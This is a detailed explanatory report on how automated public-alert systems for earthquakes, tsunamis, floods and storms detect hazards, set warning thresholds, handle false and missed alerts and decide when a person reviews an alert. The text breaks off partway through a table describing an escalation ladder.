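# Escalation, Authorisation, Audit Trails and Human Override in Automated Public-Alert Systems

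## How automated public-alert systems work and how they fail

An automated public-alert system warns people of a hazard such as an earthquake, flood, thunderstorm or tsunami. Its software does at least one of three tasks without waiting for a person: detecting the hazard, deciding to warn, or sending the warning. Some systems automate only detection, while others automate all three tasks. Weather services, geological surveys and emergency management agencies operate these systems. Warnings reach the public as a loud tone on a phone, an interrupted television programme or a siren. An alert originator is an agency with the authority to issue a public alert, or a person acting for that agency. Often, one agency detects the hazard and another originates the local alert.

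### The alert chain

An alert passes through sensing, detection, a decision to warn, authorisation, transmission, receipt and sometimes a later correction. A tsunami alert on the coast of Washington State on 29 July 2025 shows the stages clearly, because the wave took hours to cross the Pacific. The times come from the Chinook Observer's *Quake excites fears of a tsunami* (2025).

Sensors turn ground motion, water level or rainfall into a stream of readings. In one case, seismometers picked up a large earthquake off Russia's east coast at 4:25 p.m. This stage can fail if a sensor breaks, a data link corrupts a reading, or the nearest sensor is too far away. The Daily World's *Seismic stations to go dark in January, slowing West Coast tsunami alerts* reports that after the US government ended funding for nine seismic stations in Alaska, a Washington State official warned that seismic waves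 might need extra minutes to reach more distant instruments. Warnings would still go out, but later or with less accuracy.

Detection uses those readings to estimate an event's place, time and size. The first estimate for the Russian earthquake was magnitude 8.0. Seismologists later raised it to 8.8, which is nearly 16 times stronger. Real signals can also cause a system to detect an event that never happened. FOX 13 Seattle's *3.4 magnitude 'earthquake' near WA was actually from 6.0 Alaska quake* describes how waves from a distant earthquake appeared on a federal website as a separate, smaller one near Clallam Bay, Washington.

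Deciding whether to warn means comparing the estimated event with a trigger rule, which states when a signal becomes a warning or goes to a higher level of decision. The decision sets an alert level and an area. About ten minutes after the earthquake, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska told the US west coast that it was still evaluating the danger. It issued a tsunami watch at 5:19 p.m. and raised this to an advisory at 6:27 p.m. Raising an alert in this way is an escalation, which is a move to a more serious level, a wider audience or a person with more authority. A decision can fail because it sets the wrong level, covers the wrong coast or comes too late.

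Authorisation is the step that gives permission to send a proposed alert. The tsunami center does not sound local sirens. "States and communities control their siren policy," its warning coordinator told Goldstein-Street in *WA Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*. In July 2025, Pacific County's emergency agency sent its own text alert at 5:23 p.m., four minutes after the watch. This step can fail if the approver is absent and delays a needed alert, or hastily approves an unwarranted one, as happened when Washington officials sounded coastal sirens for an Alaskan earthquake that did not threaten the state.

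Transmission converts the approved message into a form that each channel can carry. A network outage can stop the message, or it may reach the wrong area. Receipt depends on people hearing the alert, understanding it and acting on it. In July 2025 residents tied up the county's emergency call centre for hours, asking whether the tsunami was real. Jefferson Public Radio's *Coastal Counties Put Heads Together To Avoid Future Tsunami Alert Glitches* reports that most people slept through a tsunami watch prompted by an earthquake off Alaska in January 2018, while others evacuated even though a watch only means that people should wait for instructions.

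Correction means issuing an update or a cancellation in response to new evidence. A cancellation is a later message, sent through the alert channel, that withdraws an earlier alert. A correction can come late or miss some of the people who received the original. After the Washington sirens, some residents complained that no alert had explained the noise or told them when they were safe, as FOX 13 Seattle reported in *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake*.

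### The Common Alerting Protocol

An alert originator may need to reach phones, sirens and television stations at once. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is the international data format that lets one message drive all of them. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), the work of an industry standards body, defines the fields. A short invented message looks like this:

```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
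  <identifier>FLOOD-0417</identifier>
  <sender>alerts@county.example</sender>
  <sent>2026-03-14T15:20:00-07:00</sent>
  <status>Actual</status>
  <msgType>Alert</msgType>
  <source>River gauge 12</source>
  <scope>Public</scope>
  <info>
    <category>Met</category>
    <event>Flash flood</event>
    <responseType>Evacuate</responseType>
    <urgency>Immediate</urgency>
    <severity>Severe</severity>
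    <certainty>Likely</certainty>
    <expires>2026-03-14T18:00:00-07:00</expires>
    <headline>Flash flood: leave Mill Lane now</headline>
    <area>
      <areaDesc>Mill Lane and Lower Bridge Street</areaDesc>
    </area>
  </info>
</alert>
```

The first three fields identify the message, its sender and its time of origin. The status field separates a real alert ("Actual") from an exercise, a technical test or a draft, so one wrong value can turn a drill into a public warning. The message type can be a new alert, an update or a cancellation. A cancellation also has a "references" field, which points to the earlier alert by its sender, identifier and time.

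Urgency describes how soon people must act, severity how bad the event could be, and certainty how sure the originator is. A certainty of "Likely" means a probability above about 50 per cent. The area can be a text description, as here, or a polygon or circle on a map. If the originator leaves out the expiry time, each receiving system may apply its own rule for when the alert lapses. The optional "source" field names the operator or device behind the alert, here a river gauge. An investigator may later rely on such fields as evidence.

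CAP checks none of the content. A message can follow every rule of the format and still describe a flood that is not happening.

### Delivery channels

Cell broadcast sends a one-way message from mobile masts to every compatible phone in range, without using phone numbers. People in New Zealand do not subscribe to the channel and cannot opt out, according to the National Emergency Management Agency's *Emergency Mobile Alert protocols for User Agencies* (2026). Masts transmit in all directions, so an alert also reaches people outside the danger area. The agency prefers this to leaving someone out, and tells originators to describe the affected area in the text. A broadcast can stay live for up to 12 hours, so it also reaches people who enter the area later. The agency recommends ending broadcasts at 9 p.m. in ordinary circumstances, because some phones have sounded the same alert again overnight.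 A phone that is off or out of coverage receives nothing, and an earthquake or tsunami can destroy the masts.

People can hear a siren without a phone, but each siren covers a small area. *Tsunami Warning Systems and Procedures*, an older guide for local officials, describes a siren station at Cannon Beach, Oregon, with an effective range of about 2,400 feet in each direction. The station runs on solar-charged batteries. Staff at the fire station trigger it by radio, and it plays recorded announcements or carries an operator's live voice. If a siren sounds only a tone, people can't learn from it why the alert was issued or which area it covers.

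Broadcast interruption breaks into radio and television programmes with an emergency message. Jefferson Public Radio noted that on the US west coast, the highest level of tsunami alert triggers both these messages and sirens, and nobody has to sign up. The message reaches only people who are listening or watching.

App notifications travel over the internet to people who have installed an app or whose phone has the function built in. Users of the app from MeteoSwiss, the Swiss federal weather office, choose which places, hazards and warning levels they receive alerts for. This reduces irrelevant alerts, but it doesn't reach people who never set these preferences.

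Cancelling an alert has a different effect on each channel. In a scenario in the CAP standard, officials cancel a mistaken warning. Telephone dialling systems then stop calling, broadcasters carry the cancellation, and highway signs return to normal. With cell broadcast, the sender has no list of the phones that displayed the alert, so it can only send a second message to whichever phones are in range by then. An app might remove its notification from the screen. On any channel, people who have already read the warning may have begun to act on it, for example by driving to higher ground.

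### Four arrangements of human and machine

Agencies divide the work between software and staff in four ways, and the division decides what happens when the duty officer does nothing.

In the most cautious arrangement, instruments and software supply information and a person decides whether to warn. Fiji's tsunami sirens work this way and sound only if someone presses a button. An official told The Fiji Times, in *Tsunami warning sirens are not automatic*, that staff verify the event, analyse the threat and consult the disaster management office before pressing the button, which triggers 13 sirens.

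In the next arrangement, the system drafts warnings and a person approves them. Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), the German weather service, uses a system called AutoWARN, which combines observations, radar and forecast models into warning proposals. Forecasters check each proposal and change it where necessary (Reichert, *AutoWARN*, 2009). The system was meant to help forecasters cope with a growing volume of data (Schröder, Reichert and Heizenreder, *The automated generation of weather warning proposals*, 2015).

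An automatically drafted warning already contains many decisions. *Generating automatic warning proposals for forecasters at MeteoSwiss* (Beusch and Mahlstein, 2025) describes the steps for long-lasting heavy rain. The software assigns a warning level to each point on a grid, merges nearby patches of the same level, removes small ones and fits the result to official warning regions. By the time the forecaster sees the smoothed result, the software may have removed a small but intense patch.

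A third possibility is that the software announces a planned alert and sends it unless a person objects within a set period. A search turned up no operating public-alert system with a stated objection period. The Swiss thunderstorm service comes closest. Its software updates the extent and movement of storm cells every five minutes without human action, while meteorologists monitor it around the clock. MeteoSwiss mentions no period in which they can block a warning before it goes out, so the service may be better described as a machine that sends warnings on its own under supervision. In summer 2026 the service moved to a deep-learning model, which learns patterns from past storms. According to SWI swissinfo.ch's *MétéoSwiss adopts AI for thunderstorm warnings*, this was the first use of such an algorithm to issue warnings.

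ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), issues alerts without human review. Software interprets the seismometer readings, and partner organisations deliver the alerts through the federal wireless alert system, an app called MyShake and phone operating systems. The only safeguards against error are in the software. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), they were insufficient in December 2025, when the system announced a Nevada earthquake that had not occurred.

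One agency can use several arrangements. DWD keeps its forecasters in charge of official warnings, but it also runs a fully automated research prototype for wind gusts, frost and rain. *Automated Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2026) presents the prototype as a way to warn up to seven days ahead with frequent updates.

### False, missed and late alerts

A false alert describes a hazard that does not exist or does not threaten the people who receive it. The Washington sirens were false in the second sense, because the tsunami warning behind them was genuine for part of Alaska. A missed alert is one that should have been sent but was not. A late alert leaves people too little time to protect themselves.

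Forecasters measure the first two with a hit rate, the share of real events that a warning covered, and a false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed. *Nowcasting of Thunderstorm Hazards with Deep Learning* (Hamann, Nisi and colleagues, 2025) reports the agency's own tests of the new Swiss model on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model had a hit rate of 65 per cent and a false alarm ratio of 38 per cent, compared with 54 and 56 per cent for the older system, so a better detector can reduce both errors at once. Near the threshold for a warning, however, the new model caught only around half of the storms. The evaluation also counted alarms that began after the storm had arrived, too late to help.

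With a given detector, a control against one error can easily cause another. Suppose a flood wave takes 20 minutes to travel from a river gauge to a campsite. This is the lead time, the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and its arrival. Software needs one minute to detect the wave, delivering the alert takes two, and the campers need ten to walk to high ground. That leaves seven minutes for human review, called the review window.

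One summer the gauge sticks and triggers a false alert, and the campers flee. The agency then requires a second gauge downstream to confirm any rise and a duty officer to approve the alert. Both checks are sensible, but when a real flood comes, the second gauge takes six minutes to confirm it and the officer takes four more to approve the alert. The alert now reaches the campers seven minutes before the water does, and they need ten minutes to walk to safety. If the flood has torn out the second gauge, no alert goes out. In its rules, New Zealand's National Emergency Management Agency tells alert originators that waiting for certainty uses up time for action.

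How much checking an agency can afford depends first on the hazard.

| Hazard | Typical lead time | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Seconds | Sensors near the origin detect the first waves before strong shaking reaches places farther away |
| Tsunami from a nearby fault | Minutes; strong shaking is the main warning | Jefferson Public Radio for the shaking |
| Individual thunderstorm | Up to 1 hour | MeteoSwiss |
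| Tsunami from Alaska to the Washington coast | 3 to 5 hours | Jefferson Public Radio |
| Tsunami from eastern Russia to the Washington coast | About 7 hours | Chinook Observer |
| Widespread storm | 1 to 2 days | MeteoSwiss |

Flood lead times range from minutes on a steep stream to days on a large river. New Zealand requires its agencies to be able to issue a phone alert within 15 minutes of deciding to do so. That is far longer than the lead time for an earthquake, but a small part of the hours a tsunami takes to cross from Alaska. But Maximilian Dixon, a hazards supervisor at Washington's emergency management division, told The Daily World that three and a half hours is not long to assess the risk, send the alerts and get people to safety.

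## Rules that turn a sensor reading into a warning

Agencies write trigger rules in advance, to be applied before anyone knows whether the hazard is real. How much risk of false alerts a rule should accept to avoid late ones depends on how much harm each error does.

### The basic threshold

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given the readings so far. Let B be the net benefit of a timely warning about a real hazard, meaning the deaths, injuries and damage it prevents minus the disruption it causes. Let C be the harm from a false alert, such as lost work, accidents during a needless evacuation and some loss of trust. B and C must be in the same unit.

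An agency that sends the alert gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Sending is therefore better than silence, on average, when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 20 and C is 1. The threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If 100 alerts each have a 5 per cent chance of being right, on average five are right and save 100 units, while the other 95 lose 95, for a net gain of 5. At 4 per cent, the alerts would save 80 units and lose 96. Near the threshold, about 95 alerts in 100 are false even though the rule is working as intended. If frequent false alerts make people slower to respond to real ones, C is higher than the immediate disruption alone, and the threshold should rise.

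B shrinks as time runs out. If a delay leaves only half the people able to reach safety, B falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. Once nobody can act, B is zero and an alert has no value at any probability.

The formula compares sending now with never sending, but an agency can also wait for another reading. If p is 10 per cent, sending now is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 units. Suppose a second gauge would settle the question, but B would fall to 10 in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × 10, or 1 unit, so sending now is slightly better. If B fell only to 15, waiting would be worth 1.5 units and would be better.

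### New Zealand's 50 per cent line

New Zealand's National Emergency Management Agency states its rule for phone alerts in words, and an alert normally has to meet all three criteria:

- **Certainty.** The event is "observed", meaning that reliable information confirms it has happened or is under way, or it is "likely", meaning a probability greater than 50 per cent.
- **Severity.** The threat is "extreme" or "severe". Extreme covers an emergency in a town, city or region where widespread deaths, permanently incapacitating injuries or destruction of buildings are possible. Severe covers limited harm of the same kinds, among rural residents or in a small part of a suburb.
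- **Urgency.** The public should act immediately or soon. "Soon" must still leave people enough time to carry out the instructions in the alert.

C / (B + C) equals one half only when B = C, so a strict 50 per cent threshold implies that a false alert does as much harm as a timely warning prevents. That is hard to defend for an event that could kill people across a city. With B at 20 and C at 1, an agency that stayed silent at a probability of 30 per cent would lose 5.3 units of net benefit on average each time. The threshold is also the same for extreme and severe threats, although B is much larger for extreme ones.

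The standard is less strict than this. It says that a qualitative estimate of probability may vary by up to 30 per cent, and that erring on the side of caution may be preferable in some circumstances. The 30 per cent can be read in two ways, both of which leave the threshold well above 4.8 per cent. If it means percentage points, an agency could send at 20 per cent, which implies that B is four times C. If it means 30 per cent of the estimate, the threshold falls only to 35 per cent, which implies that B is a little under twice C.

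Alerts outside the criteria are also possible by exception, but the originator must first contact the agency's watch leader, who consults the National Controller. This could allow an alert for an unlikely but disastrous event, such as a dam failure with a one in ten chance of happening, but the call takes time.

The best argument for a high threshold is that New Zealanders cannot opt out of the channel. Under the standard, originators should consider alert fatigue and whether an alert would lead people to expect similar ones in future. Both are real drawbacks and belong in C, but they would justify a strict 50 per cent threshold only if they were as large as the harm the warning prevents.

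### Limits on magnitude and shaking

Many automated rules don't include an explicit probability. ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, estimates an earthquake's location and magnitude, predicts how strongly the ground will shake at each place, and compares the results with fixed limits. Magnitude describes the earthquake's size at its source, while intensity describes the shaking at one place. US agencies rate intensity on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, where 3 is weak, 4 is light and 5 is moderate.

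Each delivery channel has its own limits. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026) lists them:

| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum predicted shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts (the federal system) | 5.0 | MMI 4 |
| iPhone operating system | 4.5 | MMI 4 |
| Android operating system | 4.5 | MMI 3 |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | MMI 3 |

Android divides its alerts further, into a silent "Be Aware" notification for the MMI 3 area and a loud "Take Action" alert for the MMI 5 area, both starting at magnitude 4.5 (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025, *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*). Tiers like these make sense under the formula because a silent notification wakes nobody, so its C is low and it can go out on weaker evidence. Its B is also lower, because some people will not notice it.

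According to Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, USGS set the magnitude limit at 4.5, below the level at which damage is likely, in case the software underestimates an earthquake. A large rupture takes time to grow, so early readings capture only its beginning. For the magnitude 7.7 earthquake off north-eastern Japan on 20 April 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の内容* (2026) gives a first estimate of 4.7, about five seconds after detection, and an estimate of 6.2 six seconds later.

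The shaking limit has a similar weakness. ShakeAlert predicts median shaking, so about half of all places at the edge of the predicted area should shake harder than predicted. An agency that wants to warn everyone who will feel MMI 5, but draws the boundary where median shaking is MMI 5, has in effect adopted a 50 per cent line there. *How low should we alert*, a study of ShakeAlert's thresholds, finds that such a region is too small even if the software estimates the earthquake accurately. Alerting at a lower predicted intensity reduces missed alerts but sends more precautionary alerts to people who feel little shaking.

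More than a million people received alerts after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits in northern California on 24 June 2026, CBS News reported in *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*. A ShakeAlert official said that people in San Jose and Modesto probably received theirs because of MyShake's lower limit. Alerts also reached Reno, more than 180 miles away in Nevada, because the first magnitude estimate was too high. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) that she would rather receive an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

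McGuire and colleagues argue that such alerts could be reduced somewhat. In their offline tests, raising the magnitude limit to about 5.5 did not harm performance in large earthquakes. Raising the shaking limit is riskier, because waiting for a prediction of MMI 5 instead of MMI 4 sharply reduces warning times.

### Confirmation by several sensors

A single sensor can react to a passing lorry or an electrical fault, so most earthquake systems wait until several detect shaking. The Japanese guide *緊急地震速報とは* ("What is an earthquake early warning?") describes the drawback of waiting. An earthquake sends out a fast, weaker wave at about 7 km per second and a slower, stronger one at about 4 km per second. The prediction improves as more stations record the fast wave, but with each extra second of checking, the strong wave reaches people in another ring about 4 km wide before the warning does.

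The number of sensors that must agree to trigger a warning affects the rates of both false warnings and missed events. In this invented example, each of three sensors has a 1 per cent chance of a false reading in a given period and a 5 per cent chance of failing to register a real event, and all faults are independent.

| Sensors that must agree | Chance of a false trigger | Chance of missing a real event |
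|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring three sensors to agree instead of two makes false triggers about 300 times rarer, but the system then misses one real event in seven. For most hazards, it would be better to require agreement from any two of three sensors.

Japan recorded a miss of this kind on 1 January 2024. During a dense series of earthquakes on the Noto peninsula, the software failed to pick out the waves of a magnitude 4.5 shock. A second method, which predicts shaking from measurements at nearby stations, could have caught it. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's review of its warnings, *令和５年４月から令和６年３月までに発表した緊急地震速報の検証* (2024), only one instrument had passed the limit, so the method did not meet its condition for a warning.

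ShakeAlert's first detection usually comes from an algorithm called EPIC, which needs at least four stations. In well-instrumented areas, the first alert appears about four to six seconds after an earthquake begins. McGuire and colleagues explain that EPIC gives more weight to stations that have recorded the wave for longer, so one or two of them can dominate the first magnitude estimate. The designers introduced this weighting after 2019 because the old method had underestimated large earthquakes, but in tests the new method tended to overestimate them.

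To limit the effect of errors in its first estimate, ShakeAlert restricts the alert area to within 100 km of the source for the first five seconds after the first alert, then uses the latest estimate to decide who else to warn. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4. Five seconds later the estimate was 5.5, and the restriction had prevented an unnecessary federal phone alert in Sacramento. People close to the source still received alerts at once.

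The developers test new versions of the software with two measures. The first is the share of strongly shaken places that would get at least ten seconds of warning. The second is, roughly, the share of federal phone alerts that would arrive before weak to moderate shaking. Alerting a vast area would raise the first but lower the second. A new version should raise the first in at least one important category of earthquake without significantly lowering the second.

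### The false ShakeAlert alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. The automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025) lists the initial, peak and final magnitude estimates as 5.9. The software predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after the message, light shaking in Reno and South Lake Tahoe, and weak shaking in Sacramento.

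The estimate was high enough to trigger alerts on every channel. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on. A café owner in Dayton, the Nevada town at the centre of the supposed earthquake, said he had felt nothing and received no alert (Phan, 2025, *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada*). At least one television station reported the earthquake because of the alert, according to KQED. USGS then deleted the event from its website and announced that the alerts were cancelled.

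According to a preliminary explanation USGS published in January 2026, ShakeAlert's processing centre misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border as one earthquake. Three stations produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

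ShakeAlert's minimum of four stations offered little protection here. The communications fault alone accounted for three, so one more bad station was enough to reach the minimum, and two others were bad that morning. The USGS explanation does not give the weight the software assigned to each station.

Scientists involved with the system had earlier given a slightly different account. The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) reported that Rowe said a faulty power system at one Nevada station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems and that the software should have discarded the bad data. The power failure may have caused the communications fault that USGS described, but USGS has not confirmed this.

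After the alert, the operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, and USGS said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers. Five members of Congress asked, among other things, whether USGS was considering further verification (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). A search found no later technical report and no announcement that the software changes were complete.

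The weakness may have been known before the false alert. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) write in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* that a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake off California in December 2024, a year before the false alert, had drawn attention to the system's "handling of spurious triggers". However, their paper appeared after the false alert.

Disconnecting stations is a crude remedy, because some Nevada earthquakes do matter to California. On 9 December 2024, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 39 miles east of Carson City. The first message had the correct magnitude and a location error of only 5 km (ShakeAlert, 2024), but it came 16 seconds after the earthquake began, much later than in areas with many stations. With fewer Nevada stations, an alert for a similar earthquake could come even later or not at all.

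In March 2026, the USGS detection system again listed nonexistent earthquakes at several places in northern California. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) gives magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8 and reports that no loud phone alarms followed. All were below the 4.5 minimum for phone alerts. A minimum magnitude can keep small false detections off people's phones, but it gave no protection in December, when the false estimate was large.

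### Common-cause failure

The December alert involved both separate faults and a shared one. A shared fault, or common-cause failure, makes several supposedly independent sensors or checks fail together, which can make a confirmation rule much weaker than it looks.

Suppose three sensors each have a 1 per cent chance of a false reading in a given hour. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But suppose the three send their data over one link, which has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that corrupts all their readings. The chance of three matching false readings is then at least one in a hundred, or 10,000 times higher. Even if the link fails in only 0.1 per cent of hours, the chance is about one in a thousand.

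This changes what the agency should do. Suppose a real earthquake has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in any hour and always triggers all three sensors. The table shows the probability that an earthquake is real once all three have triggered, for comparison with the earlier threshold of 4.8 per cent.

| Type of fault | Chance of three false readings | Probability that the earthquake is real | Send? |
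|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | Yes |
| Shared link, fails in 0.1% of hours | About 1 in 1,000 | 9% | Yes |
| Shared link, fails in 1% of hours | About 1 in 100 | 1% | No |

The readings are identical in each case. To choose correctly, designers have to know how the data travel as well as how many sensors there are. One remedy is to require confirmation over at least two separate links, but a strict version of that rule would block a genuine alert if an earthquake cut one of them.

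A shared fault can also cause late alerts. During the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in California in July 2019, ShakeAlert's seismic data arrived late, and the software of the time gave too much weight to early magnitude estimates. McGuire and colleagues report that only 25 to 30 per cent of the places with strong shaking (MMI 6) could have received a usable warning. No place where recorded shaking reached MMI 7 or more could have received one.

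Data from satellite-navigation stations, which track how far the ground has moved, travelled over largely separate links and arrived without unusual delays. ShakeAlert now uses these data too, but only when the seismic estimate is at least magnitude 6.0 and the satellite-based estimate is at least 7.0, so they could not have blocked a false magnitude 5.9 estimate.

### False and missed warnings in Japan, the US and on Android

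Japan has the longest set of figures. Its weather agency warns the public when it predicts shaking of "5-lower" or more on the Japanese intensity scale. Since February 2023, it has also issued warnings when it predicts the strong, slow swaying that affects tall buildings. The agency counts a warning as false if the actual shaking stays below intensity 4, which is one step under the warning threshold. It counts a miss when an earthquake reaches 5-lower without a warning.

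| System and period | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, October 2007 to March 2024 | 60 of 298 warnings (20%) | 92 of 257 strong earthquakes (36%) |
| Japan, April 2023 to March 2024 | 1 of 39 (3%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Japan, 2025 | 1 of 13 (8%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| ShakeAlert, October 2019 to September 2023 | 1 of 95 detected events was not an earthquake | 4 earthquakes not detected, 3 located more than 100 km away |

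The 2025 figures come from counting the events in the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年（2025年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025). Seven of that year's eight misses were near the Tokara Islands in the far south-west, so the high share is due more to this cluster than to a national decline.

About three-quarters of Japan's false warnings came in the two fiscal years around the great earthquake of March 2011, when many aftershocks struck almost at once and the software often treated several as one large earthquake. The agency changed its methods repeatedly. According to its yearly figures, 29 per cent of warnings up to March 2017 were false, and the system missed 43 per cent of strong earthquakes. From then until March 2024, 6 per cent of warnings were false and the system missed 22 per cent of strong earthquakes. Fewer aftershocks probably explain part of the improvement, but the share of false warnings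 remained low in the year of the Noto earthquakes.

In August 2013, Japan had a false warning similar to the Nevada one. The software combined the waves of a tiny magnitude 2.3 earthquake with noise from a seabed sensor and predicted severe shaking.

ShakeAlert's record looks far better, but it is judged by a different test. The Japanese test depends on how hard the ground shook, while ShakeAlert checks whether the official catalogue contains an earthquake within 100 km and 30 seconds of its estimate. Lux, Smith and colleagues counted seven false events by that test, six of which were real earthquakes that ShakeAlert had located wrongly. The seventh is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley laboratory's statement, in Phan's report, that the December 2025 alert was the first false alarm after more than 170 correct alerts. Perhaps no alert for the seventh event reached the public.

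None of these figures has a separate category for late alerts. In Japan, an earthquake counts as a success if the agency issued a warning, even if the shaking had already reached the worst-hit places. One warning in 2025 came 22 seconds after detection. The strong wave travels nearly 90 km in that time, so people within that distance of the source had no useful warning.

*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) uses a better test to study Google's alerts in Turkey, where phones act as the sensors. It divides the map into cells about 20 km across and weights them by population. An alert is useful if it comes before the strong wave reaches the centre of the cell, and late if it comes afterwards. A cell inside the target area that gets no alert counts as missed, and an alerted cell outside the area counts as false. A single earthquake can therefore produce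 all four results. The paper covers one earthquake in 2025, so it does not give an error rate for the whole Android system that can be compared with the Japanese figures.

Operators of phone-based warning systems must also choose a threshold. *A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) describes a detector that issues a warning when a measure of vibration signals from phones passes a set threshold. On past earthquakes, it responded 2 to 17 seconds after the first signal, and two detections were false, probably because of how people handled their phones. The paper suggests filtering out such signals so that operators could lower the threshold and detect earthquakes sooner.

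### When a learned model supplies the probability

Some systems calculate the chance of error directly. *A statistical approach for controlling the probability of false alarm* (2022) applies statistical tests to a phone network called Earthquake Network, aiming to control the probability of a false alarm, which is the chance that the system triggers when there is no earthquake. This differs from p, the chance that an earthquake is real once the system has triggered. Suppose a network triggers falsely once in 1,000 hours and a real earthquake occurs once in 10,000 hours. The network would be wrong in only 0.1 per cent of quiet hours, but about ten of every eleven alerts would be false.

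A learned model, which derives its rule from past examples, can give each new case a score between 0 and 1. This score can be used as p only if it is calibrated. For example, the hazard should turn out to be real in about 5 per cent of the cases that the model scores at 5 per cent. The formula for the threshold stays the same, but any systematic error in the score shifts the point at which warnings go out.

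A model can be good at telling dangerous cases from safe ones and still be badly calibrated. If a flood model's scores were all half the true probability, it would still rank every day correctly, so a test of the ranking would not reveal the error. With the limit at 4.8 per cent, the system would send no warning until the true probability reached about 9.5 per cent. If the scores were double the true probability, it would start sending warnings at a true probability of 2.4 per cent.

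A hit rate and a false alarm ratio, such as those for the new Swiss thunderstorm model, also do not show whether a model's scores are calibrated. They measure performance after someone has chosen the sending limit, and they average over easy and difficult cases. To test calibration, an agency needs cases that were not used to train the model. It sorts them into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of cases in which the hazard occurred. The bands close to the sending limit matter most, because an error there can change the decision to send a warning.

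For rare hazards, an agency may have too few past cases to check whether a model's scores are accurate. If it has only 20 cases with scores near 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that none was a real event even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so finding none would be weak evidence that the scores are too high. With 100 such cases that chance falls below 1 per cent, but for large earthquakes or dam failures an agency may wait decades to collect them. Simulated events can fill part of the gap, provided that the simulations also include broken sensors and failed links. A model trained without examples of one fault corrupting three stations may assign a high probability to an earthquake when such a fault makes their readings agree.

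Calibration can also lapse when new sensors, a rebuilt river channel or a change in how data are transmitted alters what a given score means, so the agency has to repeat the test after each change.

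## When the machine sends and when a person must decide

Even a well-calibrated trigger rule will sometimes be wrong, and a person who checks the readings before an alert goes out may notice the mistake. Whether an agency has time for that check depends on the length of the review window.

### The review window

Let L be the lead time, D the time the system needs to detect the hazard, T the time it takes to deliver the alert, and A the time people need to protect themselves. The review window R is then

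R = L − D − T − A

Protective action varies considerably between two invented cases, from getting under a table in an earthquake to reaching high ground in a tsunami.

| | Nearby earthquake | Distant tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (L) | 12 seconds | 180 minutes |
| Detection (D) | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Delivery (T) | 4 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Protective action (A) | 5 seconds | 60 minutes |
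| Review window (R) | −2 seconds | 105 minutes |

In the earthquake, the window for a human decision is negative because the alert arrives after nine seconds, leaving people only three of the five seconds they need. If a duty officer took ten seconds to approve the alert, it would arrive seven seconds after strong shaking began. A town farther from the source might have 30 seconds of lead time and a window of 16 seconds, barely enough for someone to notice an alarm and read a screen. People can examine the stations and software only between earthquakes.

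The tsunami leaves 105 minutes for the decision. An officer could spend half an hour checking with the warning centre and use less than a third of that time. Waiting is also likely to improve the decision, because sea-level gauges keep sending new readings. However, the time allowed for protective action has to be long enough for the slowest people in the danger area, such as care home residents. If the roads jam and evacuation takes two hours, only 45 minutes remain for the decision.

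The window is an upper limit. An officer who has a clear answer after five minutes gains nothing by waiting for the other hundred.

### A complete escalation ladder

A long review window helps little if nobody reads the message. An escalation ladder is a written list of the people who must respond to a possible warning, in order, with a time limit for each. This hypothetical ladder is for a coastal agency that has the 105-minute window above and controls its own sirens.

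| | Duty officer | Deputy at another site | Director on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tsunami centre reports a Pacific earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more | The duty officer misses a deadline or asks for help | The deputy misses a deadline or asks for help |
| Information shown | Alert level for this coast, earliest arrival of a wave, time left in the window | The same, plus what the duty officer did | The same, plus what both officers did |
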